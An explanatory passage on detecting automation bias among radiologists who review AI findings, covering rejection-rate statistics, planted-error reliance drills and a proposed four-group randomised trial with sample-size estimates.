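A hospital can track each radiologist's rejection rate every month without knowing which AI findings are correct. If a fifth of the findings are false, a radiologist who judges 40 of them should reject about eight. One who rejects none has almost certainly accepted errors, because the chance that all 40 were correct is less than 1 in 7,000. With only ten findings, that chance is 11%, so having no rejections is weak evidence of a problem. A radiologist with a normal rejection rate may still be rejecting the wrong findings.

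*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found that agreement between radiologists and AI varied from site to site. Its system also tracks the AI's outputs with CUSUM, which adds up small deviations and raises an alert only when the total passes a limit. This leaves staff with fewer alerts to handle.

Chupetlovska and colleagues warn that departments where radiologists correct AI masks may be seeing automation bias if the same model's Dice score rises over time while radiologists spend less time adjusting the masks. An unchanged model hasn't become better at outlining, so its masks may match the final versions more closely because radiologists are correcting less.

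Easier scans could also raise the overlap, and practice with the software could shorten the adjustments. To find out, the hospital could have someone outline a sample of scans from scratch. If the AI masks match those outlines no better than before, the radiologists have probably become less critical. When radiologists only look at the mask, the equivalent warning sign is a rising acceptance rate with falling viewing time.

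The AI tools also need regular testing. Paola Clauser, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), recommends that each institution test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Institutions should test the checking tool the same way after every update, or the error rates on the radiologist's screen will be out of date.

### Planted errors

When an error is planted, the correct answer is known from the start. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into AI output, record whether users catch them, and then debrief the users. A radiology drill could add a false effusion to one report and delete a real nodule from another, to test whether clinicians catch both false findings and missed ones.

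Airports already use this method. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of bags, and that screeners whose monthly performance falls too low have to retrain. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of the pictures as artificial, which makes the test less realistic.

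Planted targets can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted targets led participants in a simulated screening task to find more targets, but false alarms almost tripled and participants got no better at telling targets from non-targets. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make users distrust good advice and damage morale. They suggest giving some doctors the power to suspend drills when the risk is too high.

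The safest drill would use old scans and planted errors on a training system that can't send reports to a ward. The errors could be ones the AI system has made before, since invented ones may be easier to spot. However, the radiologists would know it was a test. A drill during live work would be more realistic, but the software would have to hold the report until someone had removed the planted error.

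### A trial that would settle the main question

If every radiologist in the hospital has on-demand evidence, monitoring can't show whether it helps. Testing this would require a trial that randomly assigns radiologists to four groups and has them all read the same AI reports with the same viewing software.

| Group | Masks and slice views | Own reading recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | None | No |
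| Always shown | On screen with every reported finding | No |
| On request | When the radiologist asks | No |
| Reading first | When the radiologist asks | Yes |

Each radiologist might read 100 CT scans, with one target finding to assess per scan. The AI report would correctly include the finding for 40 scans, falsely include it for 20, miss it for 20 and correctly leave it out for 20. All the errors should be ones the AI system made on its own. The masks should be whatever the checking tool produces, including convincing outlines of fluid that isn't there.

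The main outcomes would be d-prime for the 60 reported findings, the share of the 20 missed findings that the radiologist adds, and the time per scan. Suppose radiologists who are shown no evidence accept 40% of false findings, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between individuals. The trial would then need about 25 radiologists per group, or 100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate to 25%. Spitzer and colleagues recruited about as many for their experiment on written explanations.

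With a third of the reported findings false, the radiologists might become unusually suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues dealt with this, as Sánchez explains, by making the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A lower error rate would be more realistic, but if only 5% of reported findings were false, each radiologist would have to judge 400 of them to see 20 errors.

If the on-request group had a higher d-prime than the no-evidence group and added at least as many findings that the AI had missed, on-demand checks would have passed their most important test. If the on-request group had the same d-prime but accepted more findings, both real and false, the masks would only have made radiologists more willing to agree with the AI. If it rejected more false findings but added fewer missed ones, the checks would have narrowed radiologists' attention. If the on-request and always-shown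 groups performed equally well, that would suggest that requesting the evidence has no benefit of its own.

If the reading-first group performed best, the result would be harder to interpret, because recording a reading might help even without masks. A fifth group that recorded a reading but received no evidence would resolve this, but it would require another 25 radiologists.

Even a clear result would come from test cases, not patient care. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) similarly notes that an AI model's apparent reduction in biopsies came from a simulation. It recommends comparing the existing pathway with and without AI, including the decisions that follow the scan. For effusions, a hospital trial would have to count unnecessary ultrasound scans and drainage procedures, as well as patients whose fluid went untreated.
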